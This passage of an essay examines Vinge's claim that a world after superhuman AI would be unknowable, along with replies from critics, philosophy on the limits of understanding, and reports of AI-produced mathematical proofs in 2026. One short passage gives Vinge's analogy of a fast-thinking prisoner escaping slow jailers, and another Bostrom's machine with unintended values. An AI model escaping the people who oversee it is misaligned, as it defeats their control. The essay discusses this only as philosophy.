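Vinge had to answer many of these arguments in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the Singularity. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity tended to wander, and he wanted to keep people on one topic long enough to examine it properly. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to them. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. The discussion then moved to the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological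 optimists, where it ran for two weeks in September.

Vinge noticed that the criticism was unusual. Most people who doubted the Singularity told him that machines would never equal humans, but these critics mostly accepted that machines could. They objected to his claim that what came afterwards would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's work, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He thought it unfortunate that people had included Unpredictability in the definition of the Singularity. It was a very strong claim, because it meant that we didn't know what the world would be like after the Singularity and couldn't find out. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of their actions.

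Bostrom also predicted that superintelligent beings would colonise space in a sphere that expanded at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many of them competed, economic reasoning would explain part of what they did. His boldest suggestion was that we could predict the future from values. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligences and can influence what they value, and that advanced technology would let those beings reshape the world to suit their values. We could therefore forecast the result by asking what the people who build them are likely to want. He called this the track hypothesis, because once events were on one of a small number of tracks, they would follow it to the end.

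Bostrom acknowledged that all this assumes nobody makes a serious mistake and creates a superintelligence with values its makers didn't intend. He mentioned a machine whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. His later work treats such mistakes as a central danger, so we can't rely much on the assumption. He also allowed that we might know what a superintelligence values and still be unable to predict the result. If it wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, we might find it very hard to calculate what the universe would have to look like.

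Hanson rejected Vinge's comparison, in which humans would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand us. He didn't think minds could be ranked on a single scale, with each unable to understand those above it. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly at all, and humans can. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending abruptly, though he accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee. He objected that a great many clever people had stopped thinking past a certain date because they had heard it called *unknowable*, and he asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others off for trying.

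The philosopher Max More disputed the first premise. He argued that a human mind that ran much faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than it. He expected the effects of superintelligence to be continuous even if it arrived suddenly, and he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". If More is right, models of economies and institutions would keep working for some time, because superhuman minds would be only one influence on events.

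The physicist Michael Nielsen also questioned whether superhuman minds would drive events. Very intelligent machines might not want to take over everything that people care about, just as Richard Feynman never ran for president, or they might not be able to. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, and they mostly occupy different niches. Parts of human life might therefore go on much as before and stay as predictable as they are now.

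Nielsen then asked what *unpredictable* meant. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could give it a very high probability. An event is predictable to some extent whenever we have reason to think some outcomes are more likely than others. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world run by machines, when we could at least rule some things out.

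Nielsen's examples showed that people can discover limits on future technology long before they know what the technology will be. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists had also proved that no computer, classical or quantum, could efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, which is what most people would want to know. His argument therefore refutes the claim that we can predict nothing, but we may still be unable to predict anything important.

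### Hal Finney's insects

On the email list, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed another common comparison, that posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects. The programmer Hal Finney objected that insects probably don't understand anything, so their failure to understand us proves nothing. He pointed instead to the simple model of the world that evolution has built into their behaviour, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. We should ask whether this model works for humans in the few respects it covers.

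Finney thought simpler minds could predict smarter ones fairly well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans without predicting the full range of human behaviour. He concluded that we might be like ants to later minds and still predict some of what they do.

This is a good answer to the claim that lesser minds can predict nothing about greater ones, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. An ant colony's model of people includes food on the kitchen floor, but not a decision to build a road over the nest, which matters far more to the colony. Natural selection also took very many generations to produce the butterfly's caution, and the butterflies that weren't cautious enough died. People would have to get their model of superintelligence right much sooner. Finney's examples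 also come from species that survived.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. The first is that people will plausibly be able to create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continues for some years. The second is that such intelligence, if it exists, will bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and agreed that this implication was probably the greatest weakness of the name "Singularity".

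Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind can understand higher ones in a general way. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's more level-headed view increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's, with most of the extra ability working unconsciously. Such a creature would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which he thought fairly easy to imagine.

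Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". He also suggested how people could tell whether a Singularity was coming. If engineers went on building large software systems by deterministic methods, he would bet that complexity would defeat them and no Singularity would happen. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in the language of animals or biology. Engineers now train the leading AI systems, which are neural networks, instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Vinge forecast the methods well without claiming to know what the systems would do.

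Hanson wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, and that it was hard to object much to the softer wording. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of technical progress. Vinge's view was radical because he expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson wanted an argument for this speed.

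On 16 September, Vinge repeated his two claims and added that the form of the world after the Singularity was "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up within the hour, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had organised the discussion because he believed Vinge had a specific concept to examine, and he now thought Vinge just meant that big changes would come with superhumans.

Hanson was a little unfair, since Vinge had also ranked the possibilities that day. Vinge thought the most likely was a very fast takeoff through distributed computer systems, and the next most likely was no Singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. But Hanson was right that these opinions were separate from the definition. Someone could accept both of Vinge's claims and still expect a slow, fairly orderly change.

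Vinge made one more concession three days later. Mike Lorrey, another member of the list, had argued that the Singularity is like an ordinary horizon, which nobody ever reaches. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard it as a horizon. He still preferred the word *singularity*, partly because he doubted that the result would still be the same person. An embryo becomes a child, but the change is so great that it seems odd to say the embryo has moved to a new horizon.

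### What the reply gave up

In his restatement, Vinge no longer describes a wall that blocks prediction. He had once called the world after the Singularity "completely unknowable", which is false if people can predict anything worth knowing about it. His later phrase, "less understandable than advances of the past", is a comparison, so it can be true even if people still make many successful forecasts about that world. It also doesn't require prediction to fail at a particular date, since understanding could decline over decades.

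He also changed his claim from one about prediction to one about understanding, and the example of the passenger on the way to the airport shows that the two are different. He didn't say how to measure understanding, so it is hard to know what would count against the new claim. The word *qualitatively* keeps some of the old drama, but he never specified how large a difference must be to count as qualitative.

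Vinge also gave up the inference that a smarter mind is unpredictable, although he didn't say so. The Deep Blue argument supports a precise conclusion about exact actions, but not the claim that progress would be less understandable. That claim is about degrees of understanding, so it needs evidence about particular subjects. A fairly good argument for it is that most of our models of society are models of people. An election forecast assumes voters with human loyalties, and an economic forecast assumes workers who need sleep and get old. If other minds start to make the important decisions, these models will lose accuracy in proportion to how much they depend on human nature, even if the new minds are no smarter than we are.

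On this argument, some forecasts would fail early and others would lose little accuracy. A model of how long workers stay in a job would be useless for a workforce of programs, but a calculation of how much sunlight reaches the Earth would not change. The loss of accuracy would also depend on how much people had learned about what the new minds wanted. If they had learned a great deal, forecasters might be able to predict nearly as far ahead as they do now, and Vinge's 1998 statement could still be true.

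## Whether anything would lie beyond human understanding

By 1998 Vinge claimed only that progress after the Singularity would be less understandable than progress before it, and he never said what he meant by understanding. People who call that future incomprehensible may mean that humans could not predict events, explain them afterwards, check claims about them, control them, or grasp them even in principle. The table gives an example of each.

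| What fails | Example | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing | The ending of a good detective novel | Readers can follow the explanation in the last chapter, check it against the clues, and stop reading whenever they like. |
| Explaining afterwards | Aspirin from 1899 to 1971 | Doctors could predict that it would relieve pain, check that it had, and choose the dose. Nobody knew how it worked until John Vane found out in 1971. |
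| Checking | The airbag in one particular car | Engineers can explain it, set the force that triggers it and predict that it will almost certainly inflate. They can't test it without using it up. |
| Controlling | A solar eclipse | Astronomers can explain it, predict it to the second and check the prediction. |
| Grasping in principle | A dog and its walks | The dog can foresee a walk when its owner picks up the lead, and can often get one by fetching the lead itself. No amount of teaching will give it the idea of a weekday, which is why its walks come later on Saturdays. |

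A mind that can't grasp something, like the dog's, can't explain it either. But people can often understand things they couldn't have explained themselves. A doctor in 1930 could not explain how aspirin works but, with some teaching, could have followed Vane's later explanation. Until somebody finds an explanation, the two kinds of failure look the same, so the fact that nobody can explain something yet is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

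People can also lose control of something they understand. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. Five of those years would last the jailers about two and a half minutes. The jailers could follow any of the prisoner's thoughts given enough time, but the prisoner would still escape. Vinge called such a prisoner "weakly" superhuman because it is an ordinary human mind that runs faster.

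### Vinge's dog and McGinn's closed minds

Vinge thought that many speculations about superintelligence described a human mind that runs faster, and that a "strongly" superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. Presumably it would not, because the dog would only have the same kinds of thoughts sooner and would still not understand algebra. If some minds exceed ours as much as ours exceed a dog's, extra time won't help us understand them.

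The example of dogs shows that a species can have a limit on what it can understand, but not that humans have one. Humans would have such a limit only if there were a second step in understanding above the one between dogs and people, and the first step doesn't imply a second. Hanson had made much the same objection to Vinge's goldfish analogy.

The philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify a limit of human understanding in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason to think that humans could grasp everything. He proposed that we are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. Introspection gives us access to consciousness but not to the brain, while studying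 the brain reveals only cells and signals. He argued that theories built to explain cells and signals will only introduce more things of that sort. The link between brain and consciousness would then stay beyond our understanding, though McGinn thought it was natural and that a different sort of mind might understand it easily.

If McGinn is right, no teacher could help, because pupils can only learn concepts they are able to form. But his argument covers only one property, and it depends on his claim about what theories of the brain can introduce. Physicists have gone from tracks in a cloud chamber to quantum fields, which are nothing like tracks, so the claim needs more support than he gives it. Another objection, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a monkey can't even understand the questions whose answers are closed to it, whereas humans do understand the question about consciousness.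 This difference is real, but people who can ask a question may still be unable to follow the answer.

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden makes the weaker claim that we can't know in advance whether we would understand minds that descend from our technology. Some philosophers hold that any thinking being must share a basic structure with us, such as beliefs and desires that others can interpret, or an experience of time like ours. We could then make a start on understanding any mind, however advanced. Roden replies that we can't establish such a rule by reflecting on our own minds, because we don't know our own experience well enough to say which of its features every mind must have. Minds that descend from our technology might share none of this structure, and we could find out only by building them, becoming them or meeting them. His argument is a good reason not to assume that we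 would understand them, but it leaves open that they might turn out to be fairly easy to understand.

### Whether people can explain anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are *universal explainers*, who can create any explanation that any other being could create. He compares this with number systems. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger unit eventually runs out of symbols, but ten digits can write any whole number if each digit's value depends on its place. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump from a limited range to a universal one. In his view, beings that have made this jump can differ in speed and memory, which people can increase with machines, but not in what they can explain. He regards the claim that part of the world is permanently inexplicable as a form of belief in the supernatural.

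A related argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could do any calculation that any other machine of its kind could do, given the right instructions and unlimited time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. If a superintelligence's thinking is a computation, a patient enough person could work through every step of it.

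But a person can work through the steps without understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of the conversation. Some critics reply that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Even if they do, that doesn't show that the man does, which is the question here.

The argument from computation would also apply to dogs. With enough added memory and the right program, a dog's brain could presumably run any computation, yet dogs don't learn algebra. So something else must separate us from dogs, perhaps our ability to invent new ideas and criticise them. Deutsch accepts that nobody yet knows how this creativity works, which makes it hard to prove that it has no limits.

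The better evidence for his view is what people have already learned. They can reason about curved space and about particles with no definite position, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for either. Each such success makes it less likely that a limit lies just beyond what people know now, but is still consistent with a limit much further on.

### Explanations too long for a lifetime

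Even if Deutsch is right, people have limited time. A person doing one operation a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to do what a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second does in one second. A person might be able to follow any single step of an explanation with 10¹⁸ steps, but nobody would live long enough to finish it.

Even the shortest proofs of some fairly short theorems are enormously long. This follows from Turing and Alonzo Church's 1936 result that no machine can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If there were a general rule for calculating, from the length of a provable statement, the greatest length its shortest proof could have, a machine could do this by trying every possible text up to that length, so there is no such rule. Some proofs would be too long for even a superintelligence to find, but there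 could be others that it could find and no human could read.

The first proof of a theorem is often much longer than it needs to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page proof, which had a gap, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored him. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

A good teacher can shorten an explanation by introducing a concept that replaces many steps. A summary may instead just leave steps out, and the reader then has to trust whoever chose what to omit. This is a particular problem when a machine has written both the original work and the summary. One way to test a summary is to see whether people who have studied it can solve new problems of the same kind without help.

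Deutsch's remedy, more memory and speed, raises a different problem. Vinge argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity can't really live forever, since after a few thousand years it would be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. It would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the original. If people had to enlarge their minds a millionfold to understand a superintelligence, we could likewise reasonably doubt that humans had understood it.

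### What chess and Go players have learned from machines

Researchers have tried to teach people ideas found only in a machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues studied AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Because it can't explain its play in words, the researchers searched the numbers inside its neural network for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it selected from those it rejected.

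They then kept only the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

This is encouraging, because the grandmasters used what they had learned on positions they had not seen. But the study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from getting used to the task. The second filter also removed any idea that another network couldn't pick up. The study therefore suggests that people can learn some of a superhuman program's ideas, but gives little indication of what share.

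Shin, Kim and colleagues studied a much larger group in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They compared more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

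Players could score well on this measure by memorising the program's moves, so better moves don't prove better understanding. The growth in novel moves suggests that players did more than memorise, though they can copy novel moves too. Because the study compares different periods, other changes in professional Go may also have contributed to the improvement.

Both games have fixed rules, and a program can evaluate a move within seconds. Mathematics is closer to the problem people would face after the Singularity, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a proof will need.

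### The machine proofs of 2026

AI systems produced major mathematics throughout 2026. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) reports that in May AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and that in September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The Next Web reported that many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. The software developer Neal McBurnett checked all the Lean files and writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that they were internally consistent and that he didn't understand any of them.

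Mathematicians do understand the most important result in that release. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers thin out. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The formula's estimate is off by about 38,000, well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million. OpenAI's October result was the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which in effect allows a larger error, though one that still grows more slowly than x.

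Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October number theorists had worked through that proof and found no new concepts in it, only unexpected connections between old ones. The proof relied partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had pioneered, and both were among those who worked to understand it. With familiar concepts and experts who knew the techniques, this was about as favourable a case for human understanding as possible.

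On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalised version. Few people had expected it so soon. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October the mathematician Terence Tao had said the problem needed something beyond current AI, and had suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050. Mathematicians had long believed that the hypothesis was true, but they had not foreseen when it would be proved.

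Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

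### Checked within a day

Lean's *kernel*, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Code that the kernel accepts could still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis or exploit a bug in the kernel, so checkers must do more than run the kernel. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code.

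Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them have been formally proven, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent kernel checked the whole exported proof in under half an hour. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own check found the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

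It is hard to see how software could confirm a proof much more strongly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that this proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires it to appear in a peer-reviewed journal and withstand two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

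The two Navier–Stokes results were less thoroughly checked at the time. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's proof appeared correct but mathematicians had not yet fully vetted it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. They claimed that, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Their paper is only 79 pages long, but it depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Other mathematicians could therefore read the argument before they could completely check it, whereas they could check the Riemann proof before they could read it.

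### How much mathematicians understand

At first, mathematicians understood very little of the Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one expert who wrote that Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao said mathematicians had learned almost no mathematics from the proof, and compared it to strip-mining.

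A proof can be useful before anyone understands it. Hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can drop that assumption once they accept the proof. But they also wanted the ideas in it. The number theorist Hector Pasten, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, expected a correct *and understood* proof to complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections were only partly known. Knowing only that the proof is correct can't complete that dictionary.

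De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that people ought to be able to grasp and share a proof. A traditional proof gives readers their own reasons to believe a theorem, so in principle they don't have to take anyone's word for it. This is a good description of what mathematicians value, but people who rely on Lean aren't just taking someone's word either, since they can run the check themselves. They do have to trust the checkers, which are far smaller and better tested than the proof.

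In interviews collected in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* before Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians considered what they would think of a verified proof that no human could follow. Daniel Litt said that people might fail to understand a machine's proof because its explanation was poor or because it was too complicated to read in a lifetime. If the explanation was poor, he expected many mathematicians to work on deciphering the proof with help from AI.

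The original code looked like the second case. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments. Volunteers tried to remove code that the final theorems didn't use, but they cut only about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. Yet the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

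On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions of the proof. The table shows how long a person would take to read each at a line a minute, working 2,000 hours a year.

| Version | Lines of code | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 145 years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 2½ years |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 7½ months |

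In five days, the time needed to read the proof fell from more than a lifetime to less than the length of a university degree. The compact edition has also passed the independent checks, and Jay says an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two if Mathlib is already installed. The reading times are only a rough guide, because a line of the shorter code may well be harder to follow than a line of the original.

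Estimates of the proof's length in ordinary prose have been less reliable. Many reports gave a length of 250,000 pages, and Jay scaled this figure down to predict a readable version of under 1,300. Alpöge has since said that the 250,000 pages were a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Jay's prediction was still about right, as two written accounts have appeared, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

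Rubinstein has written a shorter guide with help from three AI systems. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, but does not prove any of them outright. He has also explained the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea, according to Root.cz, is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. As a simple illustration, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero.

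Someone who reads that example learns slightly more about the proof, but couldn't use it to prove anything new. Even the full written accounts may not make that possible yet. AI did much of the work on them, and by about 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. This would be good evidence that a person or machine can already use the ideas elsewhere, but the extension relies on three outside results, and independent checkers have not yet confirmed that it states them correctly.

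So far, this proof looks more like the badly explained one Litt describes than the impossibly complicated one. Zador, who is not a mathematician, adds that as far as anyone can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. The proof might still never become clear. In 1976, computers helped to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, and according to Tao, mathematicians still have no proof that makes the reason clear.

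A formal proof could never be good evidence for the kind of limit McGinn described, because every definition in it rests on basic notions that people chose, and every step is small enough for a person to follow. At worst, a proof has too many steps, or people can follow them all and still miss the main idea. If there are ideas that no human could form, they are more likely to concern something that nobody knows how to state in the proof language Lean, such as what a superintelligence wants.

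### Understanding each result but not all of them

People could fall behind even if they could understand each result that machines produce. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 377 results, by Quanta Magazine's count, and number theorists took up to 13 days to unpack the most important one. At 13 days per result, a single team would need more than 13 years for the whole release. Many teams can work at once, and most of the results are probably easier. But if machines kept producing mathematics faster than people could digest it, the unexplained part would grow every year.

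AI may also speed up the explaining. Claude helped to find and shorten the Riemann proof, and Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI will become better than people at interpreting proofs. The Go and chess results give some support to this hope. But it is hard to know when an explanation has worked, because readers can find it clear without being able to use it.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and finding the right proof for it. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, requires contributors to declare how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

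## The argument that people have always lived in partly understood worlds

Mathematicians who use a theorem without following its proof are in much the same position as anyone who takes an aspirin or boards a plane. Some sceptics think people have always lived like this, so a future that nobody can foresee or fully understand would be nothing new. Their reasoning is the continuity argument, which has four premises:

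1. People have never foreseen the major changes in their lives.
2. Nobody has ever understood all of the technology and institutions they depend on.
3. People managed all the same.
4. What is supposed to make the Singularity new is that it would outrun prediction and understanding.

The conclusion is that the Singularity would not bring a new kind of world. The fourth premise comes from the limit-of-prediction reading. The other three are historical claims, and much of their best support comes from people who were writing about other subjects.

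### Why nobody can foresee discoveries

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. Popper thought the body of the book showed only that this approach was a poor method, so he added what he considered a refutation in the preface. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.

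*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the examples of Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx. Malthus expected population growth to end in mass starvation, but he could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. Marx predicted that capitalism would collapse. By publishing his theory, he showed capitalists the weaknesses of their system and so helped them prevent the revolution.

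Popper found the step about knowledge convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known clearly how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

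This is true of the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes predict that they will make one, and roughly when. When biologists began the Human Genome Project in 1990, they could not have written down the sequence of the human genome, but they planned to read it within fifteen years, and they announced in 2003 that they had finished.

Popper also limited his conclusion, ruling out predicting historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The premise that people have *never* foreseen major changes is therefore too strong. The nuclear experts in Tetlock's study are a counterexample, because they had some skill at forecasting 25 years ahead. A safer version is that people have rarely foreseen changes that depended on new discoveries.

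Popper argued in a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results, because by the time it has worked them out, it is too late to predict them. The same holds for a whole society of predictors. If he was right, superintelligent machines would also face a future they could not foresee, which supports the continuity argument.

But the proof concerns only a predictor's own results, so a faster mind might still predict the results of a slower one. A machine that had already solved a problem could predict what human mathematicians would find when they solved it. Nobody has ever been in that position relative to humanity as a whole.

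### Why nobody understands the whole

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on knowledge that is "not given to anyone in its totality". Much of it concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for instance, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Nobody could collect all such facts in one office, and many would be out of date by the time they arrived.

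People can still act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, so manufacturers use less tin and buy more of its substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, and their users economise too. Hardly any of these people know what started the process, and Hayek thought it very significant that they don't need to know whether supply fell or demand rose. He compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials.

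Hayek also explained why such an economy looks steady overall. In his view, goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, and when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. He did not think the steadiness came just from chance errors cancelling out, as they do for an insurer. People can manage without understanding the whole economy because millions of them understand their own small part of it and respond to changes there. The continuity argument depends on their continuing to do so.

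People understand even familiar things less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments on this that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. The psychologists first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

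The participants rated themselves lower after trying to explain the items. They had overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than people overestimate their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Keil (2003) wrote that people were greatly surprised by their own ignorance.

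One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants instructions for connecting them, not an explanation of radio waves.

These experiments support the premise that people get by with little understanding, since someone can use a zip for seventy years without being able to explain how it works. They also show that people are poor judges of how much they understand. So if people after a Singularity reported that the world still made sense to them, that would be weak evidence that it did.

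### The industrial revolution as a Singularity

The statistician Cosma Shalizi took the continuity argument further in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). He claimed that the Singularity had already happened and was over by the end of 1918, and that people call it the industrial revolution or the long nineteenth century. He introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion" but supported it with a list of features that people expect of the Singularity.

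Shalizi wrote that technology had grown exponentially, and so unpredictably that even geniuses failed to extrapolate it. Human life had changed in massive and disorienting ways, old limits of space and time had disappeared, and people had embraced their fusion with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems for processing information, and they treated even the people they were made of "like straw dogs". These systems had an "implacable drive" to draw in more and more of the world. Shalizi chose the word *drive* because he thought *purpose* would make them sound too human. In his view, they calculate ceaselessly but are not intelligent in the way people are.

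The list leaves out minds smarter than ours, so Vinge would probably have called the industrial revolution "normal progress". Shalizi could reply that a market does something no human mind can do, since nobody has all the information that goes into the price of tin. But a market that prices tin can't also design a better market, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine could design its successor.

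Thirteen years later, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied the idea to large language models in *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023). The image comes from an internet joke that draws a language model as a shoggoth, one of the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that were made as artificial servants and rebelled against their makers. In a passage that washparkprophet (2023) quotes, Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have "lived among shoggoths for centuries" and identify these shoggoths as the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy.

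In *Shoggoths amongst us*, Farrell (2023) explains how markets, bureaucracies and democratic politics each compress more knowledge than any one person could hold. A company that makes car batteries needs to know the price of lithium but not how miners extract it. Officials sort people into categories so that they can tax and organise millions they will never meet. Opinion polls and political parties turn these people's views into something politicians can respond to. People could not run a large modern society without such systems, but relying on them leaves people in the power of things that no individual can understand.

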